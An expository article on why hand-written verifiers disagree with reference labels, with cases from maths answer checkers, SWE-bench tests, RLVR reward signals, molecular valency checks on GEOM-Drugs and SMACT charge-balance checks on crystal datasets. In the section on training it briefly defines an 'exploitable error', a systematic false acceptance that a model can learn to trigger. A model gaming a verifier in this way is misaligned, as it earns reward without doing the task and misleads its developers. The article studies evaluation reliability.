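# When rule-based correctness checks and reference labels disagree

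## Rules, labels and what each is meant to measure

Developers of AI systems use automatic checks to decide whether a system's output is correct, either to score a finished model on a benchmark or to supply the reward while a model is in training. A hand-written check should agree with the reference data for its task, meaning the answers, structures or program fixes that people have recorded as correct, but often it does not. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. A checker marks a model's answer of 12/36 wrong when the recorded answer is 1/3. The two fractions are equal, but the checker's rules for parsing and comparing answers are too brittle to match them.

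This rejection is a mistake if the question required a number, since 12/36 is then correct. If the question required a fraction in lowest terms, the checker is right, though perhaps by accident. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) ran four checkers in actual use on 2,062 unreduced fractions. One accepted every fraction, two rejected every fraction, and the fourth failed to parse the input and returned no verdict. Neither of the two that rejected everything is claimed to handle unreduced fractions.

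A *rule-based verifier*, or rule, is a procedure that accepts or rejects an output and is written by hand from theory or a specification, rather than learned from labels. A *reference label*, or label, is the answer, structure, code fix or human judgment that the reference data treat as correct. The *target property* is what the rule and the label are both meant to measure, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a crystal can exist. In the example, the checker is the rule, 1/3 is the label, and the target property is probably "this answer has the right value".

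People usually can't observe the target property directly. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, survey ways of telling whether a program has behaved correctly. They define a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer, which they say is unknowable except in trivial cases. Psychologists have the same difficulty with personality tests. They say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this concept to benchmarks for language models. The designer also partly chooses the target. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a checker makes an error when it accepts a correct answer reached through flawed steps.

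Suppose that the rule and the label each give a yes-or-no verdict on the same output, and about the same target property. Four cases are possible:

| | Label right about the target | Label wrong about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Rule right about the target | They agree, correctly | They disagree; the label is at fault |
| Rule wrong about the target | They disagree; the rule is at fault | They agree, and both are wrong |

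When a rule and a label disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both can be wrong. Suppose a rule and the labels are each wrong about ten of 100 outputs. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 82 outputs, and the rule will look less accurate than it is. If they are wrong about the same ten, they will agree on all 100, and the rule will look perfect. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes this pattern for classifiers in general, and warns against assuming that errors are unrelated when the classifier and the reference are based on the same phenomenon or process.

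### How a rule can depend on the label

An answer checker needs a label, which is the recorded answer to the problem. It extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form, and uses string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra to test whether it is equivalent to the label. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists equivalences that hand-written rules tend to miss, such as 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem, or 3 hours and 180 minutes. Rule and label disagree here when the checker rejects an answer that means the same as the label, or accepts one that means something else. The checker does not test whether the label is correct, so if the answer key has 1/4 where the right answer is 1/3, even a flawless comparison will reject 1/3.

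A valency rule, by contrast, can be applied without any recorded answer. The valency of an atom is the sum of the orders of its covalent bonds (one for a single bond, two for a double bond). A neutral carbon atom almost always has a valency of four (Nikitin, Dunn and colleagues, 2025, *GEOM-Drugs Revisited*), and a program can check this in any molecule a model proposes. The rule and the reference data disagree when a structure recorded as a real molecule breaks the rule, and either may be wrong. The rule is only partly independent of the data in practice. In the evaluations that Nikitin and colleagues examined, the table of allowed valencies came from the training data, so an error in the data could become part of the rule.

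Software benchmarks often derive the correctness check from the reference label. Each task in SWE-bench starts from a problem report in an open-source project and the code change that resolved it, which serves as the reference fix. The tests include some that fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix. The reference fix therefore passes by construction, and running the tests on it reveals very little. The disagreement to look for is between the tests and the written problem description, or between the tests and other valid fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the reference fix introduced and the problem description never mentions. A correct fix without a function of that name fails with an import error.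 According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, such tests are strict because developers wrote them to validate one specific change and never intended them as a standard for every possible solution.

### Five sources of disagreement

In a *coding fault*, the rule is reasonable but the program implements it wrongly. Chemists commonly count a bond in an aromatic ring, such as benzene, as one and a half bonds. The evaluation code for MiDi, a model that generates molecules, rounded the 1.5 to 1. Nikitin and colleagues found the same error in several later projects that had reused the code.

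Restoring the 1.5 does not fully repair the rule, because using that number can still cause a *scope error*. This happens when someone applies a rule outside the domain where it holds, and it fails. A carbon atom in benzene has two aromatic bonds and one single bond, and 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 gives the correct valency of 4. Where several rings fuse, a carbon atom can have three aromatic bonds, and the same arithmetic gives 4.5. The rejection of 12/36 is a coding fault if the author meant the checker to handle unreduced fractions, and a scope error if a user applied a plain string comparison to answers that people can write in many ways.

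The disagreement may also come from a *wrong label*. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, are wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, although an error in a problem does not always mean its answer is wrong.

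An *incomplete label* is correct but includes only some of the task's correct answers. According to OpenAI, many problem descriptions in the original SWE-bench allowed more than one valid reading, but the tests covered only one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that collected model answers marked wrong to use as bad labels. Of these, 16.4% were correct, because the recorded answers were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

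A rule and a label can also disagree because they *measure different properties*, even if neither program has a bug. GEOM-Drugs is a dataset of three-dimensional structures of drug-like molecules. Its makers obtained each structure by adjusting the atoms' positions to minimize the energy under GFN2-xTB, an approximate quantum-mechanical method. Some researchers assess generated molecules with MMFF, a simpler energy formula. When Nikitin and colleagues relaxed the reference structures again under GFN2-xTB, the energy hardly changed, but under MMFF it fell by about 16 kcal/mol on average. Low MMFF energy and low GFN2-xTB energy are different targets, so the table of four cases above does not apply here. Similarly, in formal mathematics, the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

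### Counting the errors

A *false rejection* occurs when the rule rejects an output that has the target property, and a *false acceptance* when it accepts an output that lacks it. Much of the literature calls these false negatives and false positives. Barr and colleagues call a check sound if it has no false acceptances and complete if it has no false rejections, and they add that a check cannot, in general, be both.

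*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) compares both a rule and a set of labels with independent judgments. The researchers had labelled a large number of task solutions in advance as valid or invalid, and had written a verifier to tell them apart. Two annotators then judged 200 blinded cases, and an adjudication step settled their disagreements. The adjudicated judgments served as an *arbiter*, meaning evidence or a judge independent of both the rule and the label. By that standard, 100 cases were valid and 100 invalid. The verifier rejected two of the valid cases and accepted two of the invalid ones, so its false rejection and false acceptance rates were both 2%. The labels agreed with the arbiter in 98% of cases, so they were also wrong four times. Scoring the verifier against the original labels alone would not have shown which disagreements were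 verifier errors and which were label errors.

Both rates describe how the rule treats outputs already known to be correct or wrong. Someone who uses the rule usually needs to know how likely an output is to be correct given the rule's verdict, and that also depends on how many of the outputs are correct. If a rule with the same two 2% rates is applied to 1,000 outputs of which only 50 are correct, it accepts 49 of the correct outputs and 19 of the 950 wrong ones, so 28% of what it accepts is wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separately measures how many wrong outputs a check flags and how many of the outputs it accepts are wrong. Public tests for programming tasks flagged 82–91% of the wrong programs, while constraint checks on a set of logic puzzles flagged only 35–56% of the wrong solutions. With each check, a substantial share of the accepted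 outputs was still wrong.

The *self-validation rate* is the share of the reference data, or of exact equivalents, that the rule accepts. Measuring it only requires running the rule on the labels, with no arbiter. If a rule accepts 940 of 1,000 recorded answers, its self-validation rate is 94%, and if all the recorded answers are right, the other 60 are false rejections. In *Generating Physically Consistent Molecules with Energy-Based Models* (2026), every reference structure from GEOM-Drugs corresponds to a valid molecule, yet only 88.2% pass the stability check. Xin extends the idea to rewrites that cannot change an answer's meaning, such as adding a full stop after 1/2. A checker that rejects such a rewrite has made a false rejection, and no human has to judge the case. On real model outputs, Huang and colleagues found that mathematics checkers rejected about 14% of correct responses.

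A high self-validation rate doesn't measure false acceptances, because a rule that accepts everything scores 100%. Finding false acceptances requires outputs that are known to be wrong. Xin produced some by changing correct answers by one, and found that a checker with a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000.

### From verdicts to training

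In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the rule's verdict becomes the training signal. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, scores responses with a second model trained on human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward to a response that passes and nothing to one that fails. Many RLVR systems combine this with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model produces a group of *G* responses, the rule gives each response a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and the algorithm computes how far each reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

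$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive *A* more probable and responses with a negative *A* less probable. If the rule accepts two responses out of eight, those two receive +1.73 and the other six receive −0.58. If one of those six is a correct solution that ends in 12/36, its −0.58 makes the model less likely to write it again, whereas a checker that recognised the fraction would have given it +1.29. When the rule accepts or rejects all eight responses, every reward equals the average and the question contributes no reward signal.

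Because this happens over many thousands of questions, the pattern of a rule's errors matters as well as their number, and it matters more according to the evidence Gupta and Joshi collected. *Random errors* don't depend on anything about an output except whether it is correct. *Systematic errors* depend on some other feature of the output, such as its format or a particular word. An *exploitable error* is a systematic false acceptance that a model can learn to trigger during training. The rejection of 12/36 is also systematic, but a model can only learn from it to reduce its fractions.

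## Valency and bond-length rules tested on the GEOM-Drugs molecules

GEOM-Drugs is the drug-like part of the GEOM dataset. *GEOM, energy-annotated molecular conformations for property prediction and molecular generation* (Axelrod and Gómez-Bombarelli, 2022) describes the full dataset, which contains 37 million structures of more than 450,000 molecules. One molecule can have many structures because it can twist around its bonds. About 317,000 of the molecules have experimental data on their biological or physical behaviour, but the three-dimensional structures were computed, not measured. Here the reference label is a computed structure, and the target property is whether a molecule with that structure is chemically possible.

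Researchers use GEOM-Drugs to train models that generate new molecules, and they score the models by checking the valencies in those molecules. In *Equivariant Diffusion for Molecule Generation in 3D*, Hoogeboom, Satorras and colleagues (2022) scored their model, EDM, with two metrics that later work adopted. *Atom stability* is the share of atoms with an allowed valency, and *molecule stability* is the share of molecules in which every atom has one.

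EDM generates the elements and positions of the atoms but not the bonds, so a program has to infer the bonds before it can count valencies. For each pair of atoms, the program compares the distance between them with a table of typical bond lengths for the two elements, then assigns a single, double or triple bond, or none. The rule consists of this table and a list of allowed valencies, and a mistake in the table shows up as a wrong valency.

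### Bonds inferred from distances

Hoogeboom and colleagues first applied this rule to QM9, a dataset of small molecules with at most nine atoms other than hydrogen. It accepted 99.0% of the atoms and 95.2% of the molecules. On GEOM-Drugs it accepted only 86.5% of the atoms. They did not report molecule stability for GEOM-Drugs because they knew that the lookup tables made more errors on larger and more complex molecules. Nikitin and colleagues report that 2.8% of the molecules in the dataset pass. Xu, Powers and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Latent Diffusion Models for 3D Molecule Generation*, put the share at nearly zero.

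The two percentages are so far apart because failures compound. A GEOM-Drugs molecule has 44.4 atoms on average, of which about six fail. If each atom passed with probability 0.865, independently of the others, a molecule of average size would pass with probability

$$0.865^{44.4} \approx 0.0016$$

or 0.16%. The observed 2.8% is about 17 times higher, so the failures are not independent. One likely reason is that a bond has two ends, and misreading it changes the valency of both atoms. If atoms only ever failed in such pairs, a molecule would have about 22 chances to fail and would pass about 4% of the time. Molecules also vary in size, and the small ones pass more easily.

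*SemlaFlow* (Irwin, Tibo and colleagues, 2024) used the independence formula, with an exponent of 44, to estimate molecule stability for models whose developers hadn't published it. The same formula gives a molecule stability of 0.17% for the reference data, so the estimates for the models may also be too low.

Nearly all of the rejections of reference molecules are false. *Generating Physically Consistent Molecules with Energy-Based Models* describes a different test of the reference data, in which the chemistry program Open Babel inferred the bonds, charges and aromatic rings, and a corrected valency list replaced the old one. The share of accepted atoms rose from 86.5% to 99.6%, and the share of accepted molecules rose to the 88.2% mentioned earlier. This is a scope error, because the old tables had been calibrated on QM9, which contains five elements, whereas GEOM-Drugs contains fifteen.

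Aromatic rings are especially hard to handle with a distance table. The six carbon–carbon bonds in benzene are equally long, so the table has to give them all the same order. Each carbon also has a single bond to a hydrogen atom, so its valency comes out as 3 if the ring bonds count as single and 5 if they count as double, instead of the correct 4. Some aromatic atoms in the dataset must have passed, since Open Babel classes about 26% of the atoms as aromatic and only 13.5% of all atoms failed. Many rings in drug molecules are less symmetrical than benzene, which may be why some of their atoms pass.

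The rule is also wrong about most of the 11.8% of molecules that still fail under Open Babel. The dataset separately records each molecule's bonds and charges as a line of text, which can be used to check the ones Open Babel infers. About half of the failing molecules contain a charged atom, and Open Babel doesn't reliably recover charges from atomic positions. A nitrogen atom with a charge of +1 has a valency of 4, but if the program treats it as neutral, the limit is 3 and the molecule fails. The program missed an aromatic system in 30% of the failing molecules. The inferred connections between atoms differed from the record in only 0.3% of all molecules.

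### Counting aromatic bonds

Several later models generate the bonds together with the atom positions. *Learning Joint 2D & 3D Diffusion Models for Complete Molecule Generation* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such model, JODO, designed partly because reconstructing bonds afterwards can introduce errors. The valency rule doesn't need a distance table for these models, but it does need a numerical bond order for the generated bonds, and some of them have the type "aromatic".

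Neither the 1 in MiDi's code nor the intended 1.5 is right for every atom:

| Atom | Its bonds | Valency if an aromatic bond counts 1 | Valency if it counts 1.5 | Correct valency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon in benzene | two aromatic, one single | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Carbon where rings fuse | three aromatic | 3 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Oxygen in furan, a five-membered ring | two aromatic | 2 | 3 | 2 |

No single value for an aromatic bond gives all of these atoms the correct valency. If an aromatic bond counts as *a*, the benzene carbon requires 2*a* + 1 = 4, so *a* must be 1.5. The carbon at the ring junction requires 3*a* = 4, so *a* must be 4/3. The oxygen in furan requires 2*a* = 2, so *a* must be 1.

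Chemists can avoid the problem by *kekulizing* the molecule, or redrawing its aromatic bonds as alternating single and double bonds. Each carbon in the table then has one double and two single bonds, and the oxygen has two single bonds, so all three valencies are correct.

### An allowed-valency list with the same fault

A correct list of allowed valencies would have made the fault in MiDi's code obvious, because the rule would have rejected every benzene carbon. But the list contained every combination of element, charge and valency in the training data, and according to Nikitin and colleagues, the faulty count was apparently used to compile it. A benzene carbon would then have entered the list as a neutral carbon with a valency of 3, and an aromatic nitrogen with no bonds outside the ring as a neutral nitrogen with a valency of 2.

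When the same code checked real molecules, it counted a valency of 3 for a benzene carbon, found 3 in the list and accepted the atom. The rule agreed with the data because both counts contained the same mistake. Such a rule has a self-validation rate close to 100% by construction, even if its counts are wrong.

The list lets some invalid molecules pass. It does not record that the valency of 3 came from an aromatic ring, so it also allows a neutral carbon with three single bonds, which is one bond short. Nikitin and colleagues show generated molecules that passed with this defect. Others passed with a neutral nitrogen that had only two single bonds, or with a charged nitrogen that had both a triple and an aromatic bond.

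Four other molecule generators, EQGAT-Diff, SemlaFlow, Megalodon and FlowMol, reused the code, including its fault. JODO and another model, NextMol, correctly used kekulized molecules to count valencies, but still compared the results with an unsuitable list.

Nikitin and colleagues re-evaluated six models, using 5,000 generated molecules for each. They first changed the value of an aromatic bond from 1 to 1.5 but kept the old list. They then replaced the list with one that treats aromatic bonds separately. For each element, charge and number of aromatic bonds, the new list gives the allowed total order of the other bonds. For a neutral carbon, this total may be 1 or 2 if it has two aromatic bonds, and must be 0 if it has three. Aromatic bonds therefore no longer need a numerical value.

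| Model | Original molecule stability | Aromatic bond counts 1.5, old list | Corrected list |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQGAT-Diff | 93.5% | 45.1% | 89.9% |
| JODO | 98.1% | 51.7% | 96.3% |
| Megalodon-quick | 96.1% | 49.6% | 94.4% |
| SemlaFlow | 98.0% | 60.8% | 96.9% |
| FlowMol2 | 95.9% | 59.4% | 94.4% |
| Megalodon-flow | 99.0% | 63.2% | 98.7% |

Correcting only the arithmetic lowered the models' scores by 36 to 48 percentage points, because the two original mistakes had largely cancelled each other out. Most of the new rejections were false, since the corrected list accepts most of those molecules again. When each aromatic bond counts as 1.5, a carbon at a ring junction has a valency of 4.5 and the oxygen in furan has a valency of 3, and the old list contains neither value. One such atom is enough for the rule to reject a molecule, and fused rings are common in drugs.

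With both parts repaired, the scores are 0.3 to 3.6 points below the originals. The ranking hardly changes. SemlaFlow moves ahead of JODO by less than the statistical uncertainty, and FlowMol2 ties with Megalodon-quick. The correction looks larger in the failure rate, which rises from 6.5% to 10.1% of molecules for EQGAT-Diff. Still, the impossible entries in the old list inflated the scores less than one might expect. This may be because the models are trained to imitate the dataset and aren't rewarded for the stability score, so training did not push them towards carbons with a missing bond.

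Even the corrected list checks one atom at a time, so it can miss faults that involve a whole ring. In a neutral ring of five carbons, each with two aromatic bonds and one hydrogen, every atom passes, but single and double bonds can't alternate around a ring with an odd number of such carbons. Nikitin and colleagues also report a second test, which checks whether RDKit, another chemistry program, can process the molecule as valid and whether the molecule is in one piece. Of FlowMol2's molecules, 94.4% were stable under the corrected list, but only 74.6% were both valid and connected.

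Nikitin and colleagues also tried changing the labels. They kekulized the entire dataset, which removed all aromatic bonds, and retrained the models. The share of valid and connected molecules rose by 4 to 12 points for five of the six models, including FlowMol2, which reached 86.1%. Megalodon-flow did not improve, perhaps because the retrained version was smaller. The retrained JODO also used a different training objective, so its gain may not come from the data alone. The original aromatic bonds were correct, but they seem to have been harder to learn from.

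### Broken molecules in the reference data

Some of the reference structures were also wrong. When Nikitin and colleagues recomputed the valency list from the raw dataset, they found hydrogen atoms with no bonds and neutral carbons with a valency of 2. In rare cases, the program that adjusted the atoms' positions under GFN2-xTB had failed and broken a molecule into separate pieces. The dataset still recorded the pieces as the structure of the original molecule. A correct valency rule would have been right to reject these structures.

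Nikitin and colleagues removed the fragmented molecules, which made up 0.18% of the dataset. They considered these too few to affect model training much. Such molecules can affect the rule much more, because a combination enters the list if it occurs even once. A single broken molecule can add an impossible valency, which the rule will then accept in every molecule it checks. For example, the old list allowed positively charged hydrogen with no bonds.

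Requiring a minimum frequency for each entry would remove some of these errors, but it might also remove correct entries for rare elements such as bismuth. The corrected list is still derived from data, and it allows neutral sulfur a valency of 3, although sulfur normally has a valency of 2, 4 or 6. This may be another data error that remained after the cleaning.

### Strain measured with two energy methods

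A molecule can have correct valencies but still have an implausible shape. To test the shape, researchers use a program to move the atoms to a nearby energy minimum and measure how far the energy falls. A large fall means that the original structure was strained. The result depends on how the program calculates energy, which is why MMFF and GFN2-xTB differ by about 16 kcal/mol for the reference structures.

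The mismatch also works in the other direction. Nikitin and colleagues optimised structures with MMFF and then relaxed them under GFN2-xTB, and the energy fell by 11.4 kcal/mol on average. They gave generated molecules both tests as well:

| Structures | Mean fall under GFN2-xTB (kcal/mol) | Mean fall under MMFF (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| GEOM-Drugs reference | 0.001 | 16.4 |
| Optimised with MMFF | 11.4 | 0.0 |
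| Megalodon | 5.8 | 21.6 |
| JODO | 7.0 | 22.1 |
| EQGAT-Diff | 11.1 | 28.4 |
| FlowMol2 | 24.3 | 39.4 |
| Megalodon-flow | 46.9 | 45.5 |
| SemlaFlow | 91.0 | 69.6 |

Under MMFF, a model could score better than the reference data by generating structures that suit MMFF but are further from the structures it was trained to imitate. Nikitin and colleagues conclude that comparisons based on MMFF are unreliable. Their results support this more strongly for the size of the scores than for the ranking, since both methods rank the six models the same way. MMFF does shrink some differences, and Megalodon and JODO score almost the same under it. Nikitin and colleagues still consider MMFF a useful coarse filter for implausible structures, which is how PoseBusters, a set of physical plausibility checks, uses it.

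GFN2-xTB is the right method for testing whether a model has learned the dataset, but it can't show whether the dataset is physically accurate. The reference structures are minima of that same method, so they score almost zero by construction. Earlier work found that MMFF has errors of 15–20 kcal/mol relative to more accurate methods. Testing GFN2-xTB itself would require a third source, such as measured structures or a more exact calculation.

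The energy test also shows that the valency rule does not detect strained structures. Megalodon-flow and SemlaFlow have the two highest molecule stability scores under the corrected list, but they produce the most strained structures of the six models.

### Evaluations in 2026

Researchers have adopted the corrected benchmark only in part. *Generating Physically Consistent Molecules with Energy-Based Models* uses both the new valency list and the GFN2-xTB test for its own model, EBMol. It presents the change as a practical one, because another model, SLDM, had already exceeded the real data's 86.5% atom stability under the old rule. Under the new procedure, 95.3% of SLDM's atoms are stable, against 99.6% for the data, and only 20.6% of its molecules are stable, against 88.2%. About half of its molecules are in separate pieces.

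Other work keeps the older rule. *3D Molecule Generation from Rigid Motifs via SE(3) Flows* (2026) reports atom stability on GEOM-Drugs but omits molecule stability on the grounds that it is uninformative when bonds are inferred from distances. *Autoregressive latent diffusion for 3D molecule generation* (2026) infers bonds from distances and reports both scores. In *MOSAIC*, Nadkarni, Hamel and colleagues (2026) also infer bonds from distances, but their main score requires the whole molecule to be valid and connected. Their model generates neither bonds nor charges, so the corrected list, which needs both, can't be applied to its raw output.

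Replacing the distance table with Open Babel has not produced a common standard either. *OctMole* (2026) and the energy-based work both use Open Babel, but they report molecule stabilities of 43.3% and 1.0% for EDM on GEOM-Drugs. Each evaluation found that about 42% of the EDM molecules were in one piece, so the two sets of molecules were probably similar, and the gap probably comes from how the evaluations count or judge valencies. *MDM* (2022), which inferred single, double and triple bonds from distances, reported a stability of 0.03% for EDM. A molecule stability score for GEOM-Drugs is hard to interpret without the score that the same code gives to the reference molecules.

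## Charge-balance rules tested on known crystals

The valency rule counts the bonds on each atom of a molecule. Many inorganic crystals, such as table salt, contain no separate molecules, and it is often unclear which atoms are bonded to which. Developers of models that generate crystals therefore use a different rule that checks whether the electric charges in a chemical formula can balance. Here the reference labels are crystals recorded in databases, and the target property is whether a crystal with that formula can exist.

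The *oxidation state* of an atom is the charge it would have if its bonds to other elements moved electrons completely from one atom to the other. In table salt (NaCl), sodium has an oxidation state of +1 and chlorine has −1. Some elements have several. Manganese has +2 in MnO, +4 in MnO₂ and +7 in Mn₂O₇. A crystal has no net charge, so the oxidation states of its atoms must add up to zero. For a formula with $x_i$ atoms of element $i$, each in oxidation state $q_i$, this condition of *charge neutrality* is

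$$\sum_i x_i q_i = 0$$

Magnesium oxide (MgO) meets the condition with magnesium at +2 and oxygen at −2. It would also meet it with the charges swapped, which makes no chemical sense because oxygen attracts electrons far more strongly. The *electronegativity rule* excludes such cases. Electronegativity, χ, measures how strongly an atom attracts electrons, and for every pair of elements *i* and *j* the rule requires

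$$(\chi_i - \chi_j)(q_i - q_j) \le 0$$

Magnesium has an electronegativity of 1.31 and oxygen 3.44, a difference of −2.13. With the usual charges of +2 on magnesium and −2 on oxygen, the charge difference is 4, so the product is −2.13 × 4 = −8.52, which passes. Swapping the charges changes the product to +8.52, which fails.

### The SMACT procedure

SMACT (Semiconducting Materials by Analogy and Chemical Theory) is an open-source program that applies both conditions, and it has become a standard check on formulas from generative models. Mastej, Detrattanawichai and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical filters for ultra-high-throughput materials screening and generation*, set out its procedure:

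1. Accept the formula if it contains only one element.
2. If the user has switched on the alloy option, accept any formula made up entirely of metals.
3. If the user has switched on the metallicity option, calculate how metallic the compound is likely to be, and accept it if the score reaches a threshold.
4. Reduce the formula to its simplest ratio, so that Mg₄O₂ becomes Mg₂O.
5. Look up the allowed oxidation states of each element in a list.
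6. Try every combination that gives each element one allowed state. Discard a combination if the charges do not add up to zero or, when the electronegativity test is on, if it fails that test.
7. Accept the formula as soon as one combination survives, and reject it if none does.

The procedure ignores the positions of the atoms, so every crystal with the same formula gets the same verdict.

SMACT correctly rejects Mg₂O. Its list allows magnesium only +2 and oxygen only −2, so the total charge is 2 × 2 − 2 = +2. The formula would balance if magnesium could be +1 or oxygen −4, but both states are electronically unstable.

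It also rejects magnetite, Fe₃O₄, which is a common iron ore. Four oxygen atoms contribute −8, so three iron atoms in the same state *q* would need

$$3q - 8 = 0, \qquad q = \tfrac{8}{3}$$

If all the iron atoms in magnetite (Fe₃O₄) had the same oxidation state, it would have to be +8/3 for the charges to balance, and no atom has that state. With iron at +2 the total charge is −2, and with iron at +3 it is +1. Real magnetite has one iron atom at +2 for every two at +3, so the charges balance (2 + 6 − 8 = 0). Step 6 causes the false rejection because it gives all atoms of an element the same state. SMACT's documentation page *Using validity* lists Mn₃O₄, Co₃O₄ and U₃O₈ as further examples and describes an option that lets each atom of a transition metal, lanthanide or actinide take its own state.

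The option to allow mixed oxidation states makes the rule more permissive for every formula, including wrong ones. If iron can be +2 or +3, three iron atoms in the same state contribute a total charge of +6 or +9. With mixed states, they can also contribute +7 or +8, so more formulas balance. The option is off by default, although the developers know about the problem with mixed states. SMACT's tutorial *Testing charge-neutrality of the compositions in the GNoME database* warns that the function is simple and can't handle them.

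### The exemption for metals

Xie, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Crystal Diffusion Variational Autoencoder for Periodic Material Generation*, compiled MP-20, a dataset of 45,231 crystals with at most 20 atoms in the repeating unit, to train and test their crystal generator, CDVAE. When they ran SMACT's original charge check on the dataset, only about 50% of the crystals passed. They concluded that the rule was wrong and changed it to accept every compound made entirely of metals. With this change, 91.13% passed.

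Anyone can raise a rule's self-validation rate by loosening it, so the higher figure does not justify the change. Better evidence comes from how Xie and colleagues selected the crystals. They took only entries in the Materials Project, a database of computed crystals, that came from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which collects experimentally known structures. They also required a low *energy above the hull*, which compares a crystal's energy with that of the most stable mixture of other crystals containing the same atoms. A crystal far above the hull tends to break down, as Na₂Cl would into NaCl and sodium metal. The limit for MP-20 was 0.08 electronvolts per atom (eV/atom). Most of the crystals had therefore been made in a laboratory, and SMACT was not used to choose them.

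There was also a chemical reason to expect the failures. Atoms in a metal share mobile electrons, so oxidation states are a poor guide to which metals can combine. Xie and colleagues point out that metals can mix in almost any combination. The original check included a class of compounds to which the rule never applied, and the exemption removes them. They left the remaining 10% of rejections in place, rather than fitting the check to the results by exempting whichever formulas failed or adding oxidation states to the list until the acceptance rate looked right. However, they judged the result partly by its acceptance rate, calling 90% "far more reasonable".

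Testing on MP-20 doesn't show how often the exemption accepts impossible formulas, because the dataset contains almost no formulas known to be impossible. Sodium and iron are not known to form a compound under ordinary conditions, yet the modified check accepts every formula that combines them. A fair test would need metal combinations that chemists have tried and failed to make. The exemption raised acceptance by about 40 percentage points, so at least that share of the crystals in MP-20 must be all-metal, and the check now accepts them without testing their charge balance.

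### Changing lists and options

Other evaluations still use versions of the rule that reject about half of the reference data. In *A generative material transformer using Wyckoff representation*, De Breuck, Piracha and colleagues (2025) report that 41.6% of 100,000 formulas from their model were valid under SMACT, which would look poor without the 47.2% they report for the Materials Project itself. The Materials Project figure is close to what Xie and colleagues found before the exemption, so the rule was probably treating alloys as ordinary compounds. Unlike MP-20, the full Materials Project contains hypothetical crystals, so some of the rejections may be correct.

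The verdicts also depend on the software version. According to SMACT's changelog, version 3.0 (December 2024) replaced the default list of oxidation states with one based on the ICSD. The developers' release notes (WMD-group, 2025) describe changes to how version 3.1 treats metallic compounds. In *Open Materials Generation with Stochastic Interpolants*, Höllmer, Egg and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of two earlier generators and found small differences from the published values, which they attribute partly to the new list. Mastej and colleagues, who used version 4.0.0 with the alloy and metallicity options on, found that 96.5% of MP-20 passes the neutrality rule alone and 94.6% passes when the electronegativity rule is added.

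Höllmer and colleagues also found that the charge rule had been overriding the labels in tests of crystal structure prediction, where a model receives the formula of a real crystal and has to predict how its atoms are arranged. Earlier evaluations counted a correct prediction only if it also passed SMACT and a check on the distances between atoms. About 10% of the MP-20 test crystals fail the charge rule, so a model could reproduce one of them and get no credit. Without the filter, the score of the model DiffCSP rises from 52.5% to 57.8%, and FlowMM's rises from 60.0% to 66.2%. Höllmer and colleagues report both versions but argue that the filtered score is not a reasonable measure of what a model has learned.

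Oxidation-state rules can also affect the reference data. The Materials Project corrects some of its computed energies, and the size of the correction depends on which elements its software treats as negative. In a forum post, *MaterialsProject 2020 Compatibility was implicitly changed from v2024.7.18*, a user examines a changed correction for Au₄Sb₈, a compound of gold and antimony. The old software assigned gold a negative oxidation state and antimony a positive one, and applied no correction. After an update to the candidate oxidation states, it treated antimony as negative and lowered the energy by 0.13 eV/atom. The user calls this an edge case, but the change is larger than the 0.08 eV/atom limit that Xie and colleagues used to select stable crystals.

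### A replacement rule calibrated on its reference data

Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025), in *LeMat-GenBench*, a benchmark for crystal generators, replaced SMACT because they believed it rejected too many real compounds. They drew five random samples of 1,000 structures from LeMat-Bulk, a collection of about five million computed structures, and applied both SMACT and their own check:

| | Accepted by SMACT | Rejected by SMACT |
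|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the new check | 81.7% | 12.6% |
| Rejected by the new check | 1.0% | 4.7% |

The 12.6% is 631 of the 5,000 structures. Many contain rare-earth elements, metalloids such as boron (70 of the 631), or elements with several oxidation states. Betala and colleagues regard them as false rejections by SMACT.

Their check accepts metallic compounds outright. For other compounds, it uses a program that assigns oxidation states from the crystal structure. If this fails, it looks for any neutral combination of states that occur in LeMat-Bulk or the ICSD. If that also fails, it tries every state recorded for each element, and rejects the formula if the more electronegative elements tend to have the more positive states.

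The acceptance rate is higher partly because the check takes some of its allowed states from the same collection that Betala and colleagues use to test it. The valency list in MiDi had the same weakness. LeMat-Bulk is also a poorer standard than MP-20 because it includes many crystals that nobody has made. In the benchmark's energy test, only about 30% of a sample from Alexandria, one of the databases in LeMat-Bulk, lay within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull. Some of the 631 structures may therefore be implausible, and SMACT may have rejected them correctly.

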